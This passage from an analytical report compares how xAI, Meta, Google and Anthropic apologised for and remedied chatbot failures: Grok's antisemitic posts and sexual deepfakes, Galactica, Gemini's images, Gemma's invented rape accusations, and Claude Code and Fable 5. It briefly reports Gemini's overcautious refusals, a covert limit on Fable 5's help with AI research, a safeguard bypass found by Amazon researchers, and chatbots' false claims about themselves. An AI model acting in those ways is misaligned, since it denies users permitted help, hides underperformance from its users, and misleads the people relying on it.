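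Outsiders found gaps in xAI's explanation. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself, in a thread with no earlier bigoted posts, which copying other users cannot explain. The prompts on GitHub also showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted this instruction on 8 July. The instruction was not among the three lines that xAI blamed.

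xAI also maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That seems too strong. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the model must have supplied that content, and a differently trained model might have answered the same instructions with mere rudeness. Outsiders could not settle the question because they could not rerun the bot as it had been on 8 July.

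### Scoring the apology

In a full apology, the company admits what happened, accepts responsibility, names the people it harmed, repairs the harm as far as it can, and changes what it does. The table scores xAI's July text out of two on each of these five parts. The scores are a matter of judgement.

| Part | xAI's text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of fact | Called the behaviour "horrific" and gave its cause and duration, but did not mention antisemitism or Hitler | 1 |
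| Responsibility | Apologised as "we", but attributed the posts to old code and other users' extremism | 1 |
| Naming those harmed | Referred only to the "many" who had experienced the behaviour | 0 |
| Repair | Offered nothing to the people whom the posts had attacked | 0 |
| Change | Announced that it had removed the code and restructured the system, but did not explain why the checks promised in May had failed | 1 |

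The apology therefore scores three points out of ten. The easiest omission to fix was its failure to name who was harmed and how. xAI could have written, at no expense, that Grok had praised Hitler and insulted Jewish people, and apologised to them. Instead, it posted the statement from Grok's own account and opened with an update on where the bot had been. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* notes that the text appears to come from the company and not from the chatbot, but readers had to infer this.

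Research suggests that xAI's apologies were weak in what matters most. Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount, in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (2016), had 755 people rate apologies with different components. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by an offer of repair. The participants were judging a job applicant who had made an accounting error, so the results may not fully apply to a company that has insulted strangers.

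It is hard to say what repair xAI could have offered. As with Lee Luda's hateful replies, an insult to a whole group rarely gives any one member a legal claim. Deleting the posts was probably the most useful practical step. The apology was therefore likely to be the only redress for most of the people insulted by Grok's posts, which is a reason to expect more of it. OpenAI's postmortem on GPT-4o was better on admission and change, because the company conceded a bad decision as well as a technical fault, but OpenAI offered those affected no more than xAI did.

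### Sexual images of real people

xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could take a photograph from a stranger's post, ask Grok to undress the person in it, and circulate the result on the same network. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people depicted.

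The most cited figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It analysed a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X over 11 days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million in nine days.

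Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is less certain than "at least" suggests. It is extrapolated from roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, and a sexualised image of someone who looks like a child may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The group also did not examine users' requests, so its total of 3 million includes images of invented people and perhaps of some who had consented. However, it covered only 11 days and only public posts, so it missed any images made outside those limits. The number of real people harmed is unknown, but even a small fraction of these totals would be very large.

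### Restrictions in stages

X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The state of Virginia later alleged in a lawsuit that this "simply made that generation profitable". Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans in the two days after the change.

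On 14 January xAI went further and restricted image editing for all users, Muvija M (2026) reported the next day in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* describes limits on editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and blocks on some functions in places where such images are illegal.

The January restrictions suspended the feature only partially. Virginia alleges that users could still make sexualised images through Grok's separate app and website. Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced them even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). Virginia's own investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued in November, according to *Two states are suing Musk's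 AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Ten months after the restrictions began, it was still unclear whether they worked, whereas xAI had stopped the antisemitic posts in 16 hours.

One reason may be that in July xAI was undoing a mistake, whereas the image tool was closer to what it had meant to sell. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode". Grok's system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Virginia found this evidence about the later scandal in prompts that xAI had published, in keeping with the openness it promised after the first. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

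Around New Year, a user asked Grok to write an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok posted one expressing deep regret, and some news outlets reported it as a statement from xAI. When a chatbot writes an apology on request, its maker has not admitted anything or committed to any remedy.

In a statement of 23 November 2026, the company instead blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get round its safeguards. The statement, quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), called such images abhorrent and said the company had "acted promptly" to tighten the safeguards. The company had already sued one such user in July, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Users who ask for these images deserve blame, but xAI decided which requests its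 tool would accept, and its own restrictions in January showed that it could refuse more of them.

The contrast with July may partly reflect legal risk. Few people could sue over the antisemitic posts, so apologizing for them carried little risk for xAI, but anyone Grok had undressed in images might quote an admission in court.

### No account, no contract, no channel

Unlike a paying customer, a woman whose photograph a stranger edited with Grok may have no contract with xAI and no account through which the company could reach her. She may not know the image exists. xAI knows which account requested the image but usually doesn't know who is in it, and using face recognition to find out would create a new privacy problem.

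X could still have given notice when a user started from a photograph in an X post, by tracing the post and alerting the account that published it. The alert would have reached many of the people depicted, or at least someone who knew them. It would not have helped when a user uploaded a picture from elsewhere, such as a family album.

The measures xAI announced in January concerned future images and did not include notice or compensation for people in existing ones. Those people could ask X to take down a post only after they had found it, and by then somebody could have saved and reposted a copy. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that more than a quarter of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

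Regulators offer limited help with removal. In Britain, platforms must let people report illegal content and take it down swiftly once they know of it. But Ofcom, the media regulator, does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove, as Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* explains. Ofcom judges whether a platform's systems are adequate, so a victim who complains cannot expect it to order the removal of her picture.

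### The investigations

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it is examining how X handled the images, not how xAI built the tool that made them. Ofcom also announced an audit for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from its own accounts and devices. Nobody outside OpenAI tested the GPT-4o rollback in this way.

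On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including its handling of reports and complaints. It set aside the duties on protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks, which Ofcom did not directly connect to the Grok reports. Ofcom is still gathering evidence and has not yet issued provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but a fine would not compensate anyone in the images.

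The European Commission was also still investigating in early December under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If the Commission accepts that a platform can leave its own chatbot out of such a report, the duty will do little for people who never deal with the company but depend on it to anticipate harm to them.

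California opened an investigation in January 2026, but Virginia and Oregon were the first American states to sue, on 23 November, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both states are suing under consumer protection law and accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, restitution for consumers, the surrender of any unlawful gains and an order to stop the violations. Oregon's law allows up to $25,000 per violation.

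Consumer law is poorly suited to harm done to people who were not users. In the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Jones describes the case as justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X and were misled". Someone who never joined X bought nothing from it and relied on none of its promises, so she may get no restitution, though a court order could protect her from future images. Oregon also argues that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable in itself. That claim better fits the harm to non-users because it does not depend on what the company told its users.

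### What the people in the images have won

Compensation for the people depicted will have to come mainly from their own lawsuits. In a proposed class action in federal court in California, women are suing xAI over sexual deepfakes of them. They have won two procedural rulings, neither of which decides whether xAI is liable. In July 2026 the judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Anonymity matters because a woman who sues under her own name helps strangers connect her with the images. In September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

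Another group is suing over abuse images made from childhood photographs. One plaintiff, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate more than 7,000 such images from a picture of her at 11, and that the images spread online. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), the plaintiffs report severe distress, humiliation and continuing anxiety. They are also suing Stability AI, which released an early image model whose safeguards other developers could bypass.

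These plaintiffs have some advantages over the families suing OpenAI. The image itself is the injury, so they don't have to show how months of conversation affected a person's mind. Those who never accepted xAI's terms of service should also not be bound by any limits those terms place on lawsuits. But a user requested each image, and xAI can argue that the user caused the harm. The plaintiffs' answer will probably depend on whether xAI could foresee such requests and block them, as the plaintiffs say its competitors did.

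Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI uses abusive images generated by Grok as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If so, removing the images would not be enough, because models trained on them would remain in use. The plaintiffs would then have a strong argument for the remedy the FTC used against Everalbum, which was deletion of the models as well as the photographs.

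## Withdrawals by Meta and Google: Galactica, Gemini's images of people, and Gemma

xAI could change the Grok bot for everyone at once because it ran the bot itself. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this power, though it still controls its own websites. Meta ran into this limit with its science model Galactica in 2022, and Google with its Gemma models in 2025. In both cases the company closed the easiest way to try a model that invented facts, while other people kept their copies. Google had more control in 2024, when it paused Gemini's images of people, because the feature ran only on its own computers.

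### Galactica: a demo that lasted three days

Meta launched Galactica, an assistant for scientists, on 15 November 2022 with a public online demo. Meta had trained the model on papers, textbooks and encyclopedias, but users soon found that it invented papers and wrote encyclopedia articles on subjects such as bears in space. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*.

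The Galactica team thanked people for trying the demo and said it had "paused the demo for now", in a statement that *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces. The team gave no reason and did not apologise. Snoswell and Burgess report in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022) that Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the negative reaction.

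The statement offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them, but access was not limited to them. Twelve days after the demo closed, Snoswell and Burgess noted that anyone could still use the code. The weights also stayed on Hugging Face, where the page for the largest version, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B*, shows 701 downloads in a month.

Leaving the weights up was defensible. The demo was risky because a student could mistake its output for real science, whereas somebody who downloads a model of this size probably knows what it is. Researchers also need the faulty version to find out what went wrong. But Meta could have explained the withdrawal on the model's page. The page warns that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", or making things up, and cautions against using it in products without safeguards, but it does not mention that Meta closed the public demo.

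### Gemini: a six-month pause

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Users soon shared its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and complained that Gemini refused to draw white people. Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

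The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The first was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to look alike, but had not accounted for requests where a range would be wrong, such as those about a particular historical group. The second was that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. The tuning would explain the images of Vikings, and the excess caution would explain the refusals.

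Raghavan explained the fault clearly but did not say how Google missed it or discuss the tests it ran before launch. Pictures of historical people seem an obvious thing to test in a feature designed to vary people's appearance.

He apologised to users that "the feature didn't work well". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was franker with staff. In a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and called this "completely unacceptable". Google should have told the offended users the same. Pichai also promised a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

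Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people in late August, about six months after pausing it. Paying users would get the feature first, starting in English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reported that the feature would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, or gory, violent or sexual scenes.

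Google handled the withdrawal of Gemini's images of people better than xAI later handled Grok's sexual images. Google switched off the whole feature while it worked on a repair, whereas xAI restricted its tool in stages and left gaps. Google's decision was also easier, because the feature was three weeks old and few people could have depended on it. The harm was mainly offence and historical inaccuracy, which are easier to put right than a false accusation against a named person, so a repair and a candid apology would have been roughly enough.

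### Gemma: removed from a website, still in circulation

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models so that developers can build them into their products. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try Gemma in AI Studio, a Google website for developers.

On 29 October Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, confronted a Google executive at a Senate hearing. She said Gemma had invented child rape accusations against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck and had falsely claimed that she defended him. The executive replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was working to reduce them.

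The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Pichai about a false accusation against herself. In reply to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had described an allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign and supplied links to news articles. The trooper, the allegation and the articles did not exist, and her campaign had taken place in 1998. She gave Google a week to:

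- explain how and why the model had produced the accusation;
- describe what it had done to find and remove political bias in Gemma;
- identify the tests and filters that should have prevented the output, and explain why they had failed;
- list the measures it would take to remove the false material and stop the model from producing more.

She also told Google to shut the model down "until you can control it". She did not ask Google to pay compensation or to alert developers who had downloaded Gemma.

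Late on Friday 31 October, hours after Blackburn published her letter, Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, according to Whitwam's *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (2025). Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use the models through an API.

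Google replied to Senator Blackburn on 6 November. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes the letter, in which Google blamed "technical issues" common to all large language models and denied any political bias. Google wrote that small open models like Gemma "are not designed to be factual assistants", and that problems arise when consumers use them and enter a misleading premise. The last point is weak because Blackburn's example was a question, and the model could have answered no.

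Google's denial of political bias has better support. *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (Castro, 2025) found that the model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators. But a model that invents crimes for politicians of both parties can harm more people than a biased one. Castro also found that only the smallest version of Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, gave the false answer about Blackburn. Google could therefore have warned developers about that version or replaced it. Instead it removed the whole Gemma family from one website and left the faulty version available to developers.

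In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) correctly objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, so Google had not contained the model. She also argued that the fault was avoidable because Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not make the same accusation. The comparison only partly supports her argument, because a very small model can store far fewer facts than Gemini. However, Google might have trained even a small model to decline questions about crimes by named people. Blackburn now wanted Google to shut down its AI models completely, which would have deprived many people of working products without stopping any downloaded copies of Gemma.

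Gemma returned to AI Studio in April 2026 with a new generation, Gemma 4. Google offered the two larger versions there and the two smaller ones in a separate app. By then developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times, twice the figure Blackburn had cited in November. This figure counts every download of every version, not users, as Castro had pointed out about the earlier one.

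### What a lab can still do about public weights

In European product law, a recall means getting back a product that consumers already have, which nobody can do with copied files. The lab can still try to persuade people who hold copies to act, though it usually doesn't know who they are.

A notice about the fault is the most direct way to warn people who use the model. A hosting site that requires people to log in could message the accounts that downloaded the model, but not anyone who got a copy from somebody else. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the generations before Gemma 4, require developers who pass on a copy to include the terms and, if they hand over the files, a short text file that links to the terms. Google could publish a fault notice at the same address. But developers have no reason to keep checking a link to a legal document, and they don't have to give the text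 file to people who use Gemma through their hosted apps.

A lab can also release a corrected version. Google's original terms for Gemma required developers to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Willison (2024) disliked this clause because one of the main reasons to run your own model is to avoid updates that break tested prompts. The current terms omit it and provide only that Google may update Gemma. Restoring the duty would give developers a reason to replace a faulty version, though Google would struggle to enforce it against people it cannot identify.

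Google's other powers under the terms are aimed at misuse. Google can end a developer's licence only if the developer has broken the terms, and the developer must then delete every copy. A developer who follows the terms can keep a model that Google knows to be faulty. Google also reserves the right to restrict improper use "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot remotely restrict a copy on a computer with no internet connection. Gemma 4 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that gives Google neither power.

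A lab can cheaply and easily add a warning to a model's page. For example, Google could warn that the smallest Gemma 3 model may invent accusations against real people. This would help developers who are still choosing a model, but those who have already downloaded it might never visit the page again. People using an app built on the model may not know which model it contains.

Removing the weights from hosting sites would stop new downloads there but would make the model harder to study. It would also miss most of the copies that developers have changed. Google counts more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, and a host would have to identify which ones derive from the faulty version and still have its fault.

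### Correction, suppression or damages

A person whom a model falsely accuses of a crime may want the company to correct the statement, stop the model from repeating it, or pay damages.

Correction should require the least proof, because the person only has to show what the model produced and that it is false. A newspaper can print a correction for roughly the same readers who saw the mistake, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. The company would have to search stored conversations for the person's name and message the users who received the falsehood. A company that hosts its model may have those records, but if a developer runs a downloaded copy, only that developer could have them.

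Suppression keeps future readers from seeing the statement. The person should show that the model keeps producing it, and the company can then block answers that connect the name with the accusation. The company should also ask for evidence that the accusation is false, because a politician might want a true one blocked. A crude filter could also hide accurate information about someone else with the same name. The company can block these answers for all users only if it hosts the model.

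Damages compensate for harm already done, but they require far more proof, as Starbuck's lawsuit against Google illustrates. He alleges that he first complained in December 2023, after Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help, then told him two months later that she had failed and had resigned. Google's legal department received two more letters from him in the summer of 2025. The suit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced after those letters, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

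Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck sued in Delaware, where a plaintiff must prove that a statement was defamatory and referred to him, that a third party received it and would understand it as defamatory, and that it injured him. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible at Google knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was ("actual malice").

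Starbuck has little evidence of who received the statements. He describes two people who asked him about such claims, but does not name them. He also relies on Google's AI, which told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, notes that the judge called the second claim "sensational". Both claims deserve little weight, because chatbots also produce false statements about their own makers, as when ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it was alerting OpenAI. But at this stage Delaware law requires only that a claim could possibly succeed, so the judge let Starbuck use them. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

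His letters to Google are more persuasive. If they identified these falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them, Google may have known what its AI was producing. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host lost in a Georgia court in May 2025 partly because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the particular answer would probably be false. His argument that OpenAI knew its model could hallucinate was not enough. The court also relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users that it might be wrong. Google also cited its own warnings, but Judge Adams would not consider that argument without evidence of which users had seen them.

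Other courts are considering Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. In 2024 Raghavan recommended Google Search to people who wanted more reliable information than Gemini's. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence. A federal judge let part of his suit proceed in September 2026. This may be a better sign for plaintiffs than Starbuck's ruling, because federal courts require a plausible claim, not just a possible one. Keene amended his complaint on 14 October to allege that the false statements had continued into late September, long after he complained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). No court has decided whether his allegations are true.

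A Munich court has gone further and held Google directly liable, treating AI Overviews as Google's own content rather than as protected search results. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Companies can also settle such disputes privately. In April 2025, Starbuck sued Meta over similar statements. He settled in August and then advised Meta on political bias in AI.

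Damages would be a poor remedy for Blackburn, and correcting and suppressing the accusation would fit her complaint better. She is a public figure, she did not describe warning Google earlier about this accusation, and in her letters she identified nobody who believed it. A private person who lost a job over a false accusation would have a stronger case for damages, because private plaintiffs can often win by proving negligence instead of actual malice.

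If a downloaded copy of Gemma generates an accusation against someone, that person may not know whom to notify. Google's terms make developers and their users solely responsible for the model's output, but the accused person never agreed to those terms. A complaint to Google might establish that Google knew of the fault, but Google could not correct the downloaded copy. The developer could correct it, though the accused person would first have to find out who the developer is.

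## Anthropic in 2026: usage credits for Claude Code and refunds for Claude Fable 5

Customers who paid for a service and did not get it are in a simpler position than people defamed by a chatbot, who have to prove a great deal before a court will award damages. Anthropic had to deal with two groups of such customers in 2026. In April it reset subscribers' usage limits after its programming tool, Claude Code, had performed badly for weeks. In June it reportedly offered refunds to some subscribers after a US government order led it to switch off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch.

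### Three faults in Claude Code

From early March 2026, some developers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. In a postmortem on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models.

| Change | Released | Undone | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
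| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Users of the same two models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed to freeze. The company knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Although it added notices explaining how to switch back, most people stayed on the default, which suggests that telling users about a worse setting does little to protect them from it.

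The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of each recent conversation to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every turn, and it drops the copy after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once so that there was less text to process. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also stopped Anthropic from reusing its processed copies, which the company believes is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

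This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from employees who tried to reproduce it. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

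The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

Some customers reported a far larger decline. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's 3% comes from one evaluation of prompt changes, while Kennedy's team tracked defects, security issues and completed tasks in its own work. But Kennedy's figure comes from a single firm, and no outsider has measured the combined effect of the three faults. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability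 in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, but a one-point difference between two models is not evidence about the faults.

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently worsened Claude's answers in August and early September. It admitted that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting and promised more sensitive tests. It offered no credit or refund in the postmortem. The April 2026 reset was therefore a better remedy than customers had received before, but Anthropic's evaluations had again missed a decline that users noticed. This time it promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

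### What the reset was worth

Many users were angrier about the delay than about the faults. Nolan reports that Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Kennedy was glad to get an explanation but called the month it took "crummy". Others said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been open and pointed to its postmortem.

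Some customers also suspected that Anthropic had made Claude Code worse to save computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The suspicion was reasonable, because all three changes would have reduced the computing each user needed if they had worked as planned. It remains unproven, and nobody independent has examined the company's reasons.

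Subscribers get a usage allowance that refills at regular intervals. On 23 April Anthropic refilled it early for every subscriber. This was a sensible remedy for people whose allowance the bug had drained, and it didn't require them to file a claim. But subscribers close to their limit gained a lot, those whose allowance had just refilled gained almost nothing, and those who had already cancelled in frustration gained nothing. The refill also didn't compensate anyone for the hours they had spent correcting Claude's work.

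The faults may also have left bad code in users' projects. Kennedy warned that inexperienced developers would not notice the flaws and would build them into finished products, where they could harm people who had never used Claude. Anthropic could probably have identified many of the affected sessions, because an hour of inactivity triggered the bug, and advised those users to check their code. The postmortem mentions no such notice. OpenAI gave developers similar advice after its image-handling bug. A warning would have helped a customer that had shipped faulty software more than extra usage would.

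Anthropic did not apologise in the postmortem either. It wrote that "this isn't the experience users should expect" and thanked the people who had sent examples.

### Three days of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

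Anthropic almost immediately dropped a policy of covertly limiting how well Fable 5 could help with AI research, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A hidden limit is worse for customers than an announced one, because they can't ask for a refund or switch to another model over a weakness they don't know about.

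On Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

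Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials may have contacted the company earlier that day, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) cites a New York Times report that they did so at about 1:15 pm and gave it roughly 90 minutes. On either account, customers had no useful warning, let alone the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before it retires a model.

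People disagree about whether Fable 5 was flawed enough to justify this. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and it argued that no company can make safeguards impossible to bypass. The government has not published its technical case. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous the underlying model could be. Anthropic's comparison with other models is relevant evidence, but the company ran those tests itself and had a strong reason to want its product back.

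Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow weakness. The order made the company cut off access, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it also had to notify or pay customers, so the order was less than a full recall.

Anthropic apologised for the shutdown, which it blamed on the government, writing, "We apologize for this disruption to our customers." It had not apologised for the Claude Code faults, which it accepted as its own.

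### Refunds for people who cancelled

According to Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, payments are non-refundable except where its consumer terms or the law provide otherwise. Customers in the UK and the European Economic Area may get a partial refund within 14 days of buying.

Anthropic reportedly made an exception for Fable 5. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, describes refunds for people who upgraded to a Pro, Max or Team plan between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. The refunds were prorated and covered only the unused part of the billing period. Tech Jacks Solutions could not confirm these dates on any Anthropic page, though Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* gives much the same terms.

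The starting date was a reasonable way to identify people who had paid specifically for Fable 5, since somebody who upgraded just after the launch probably wanted the new model. Luka similarly used a date to decide who could have the old Replika back. But Anthropic's customers had to cancel their whole plan to get a refund, and so lose the Claude models that still worked. They also had to decide by 20 June, 11 days before Fable 5 returned, when nobody knew whether it would.

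Refunds were also awkward to claim. TechTimes' *US Government Pulls Anthropic's Fable 5 Offline* (2026) reports that users had to cancel in a desktop browser because the mobile app could not do it, and that anyone who had subscribed through Apple had to request the refund from Apple. Some people received an offer by email, while others had to apply through customer support.

新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026) describes complaints from users who had paid $220 and could get back only about half. One said Anthropic would refund only part of the upgrade cost, had ended all access and would not allow a return to a cheaper plan. Others said the company had ruled them ineligible because they had cancelled too quickly. These are users' own posts, so they don't show how often this happened. But refusing refunds to people who cancelled as soon as the model disappeared would be hard to defend,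 because they had an especially clear reason to ask for one.

### The conditions for Fable 5's return

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong.

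The repair made the product slightly worse for ordinary customers because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic disclosed this but offered no discount.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It did not say which of these commitments, if any, the government had required. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company had just begun preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to reduce the risk of another sudden shutdown.

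Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are also drafting a way to score weaknesses in safeguards. A weakness would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find. An agreed scale could help companies and governments decide when a weakness is serious enough to withdraw a model, but it would not determine what the company then owes its customers.

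### Free days and a $100 credit

Subscribers who stayed got back some of their lost time with Fable 5. Anthropic had originally included the model in paid plans until 22 June, which would have given them 14 days, but they got only the first four, the last of them cut short. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for another seven days, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that this was less than the original offer.

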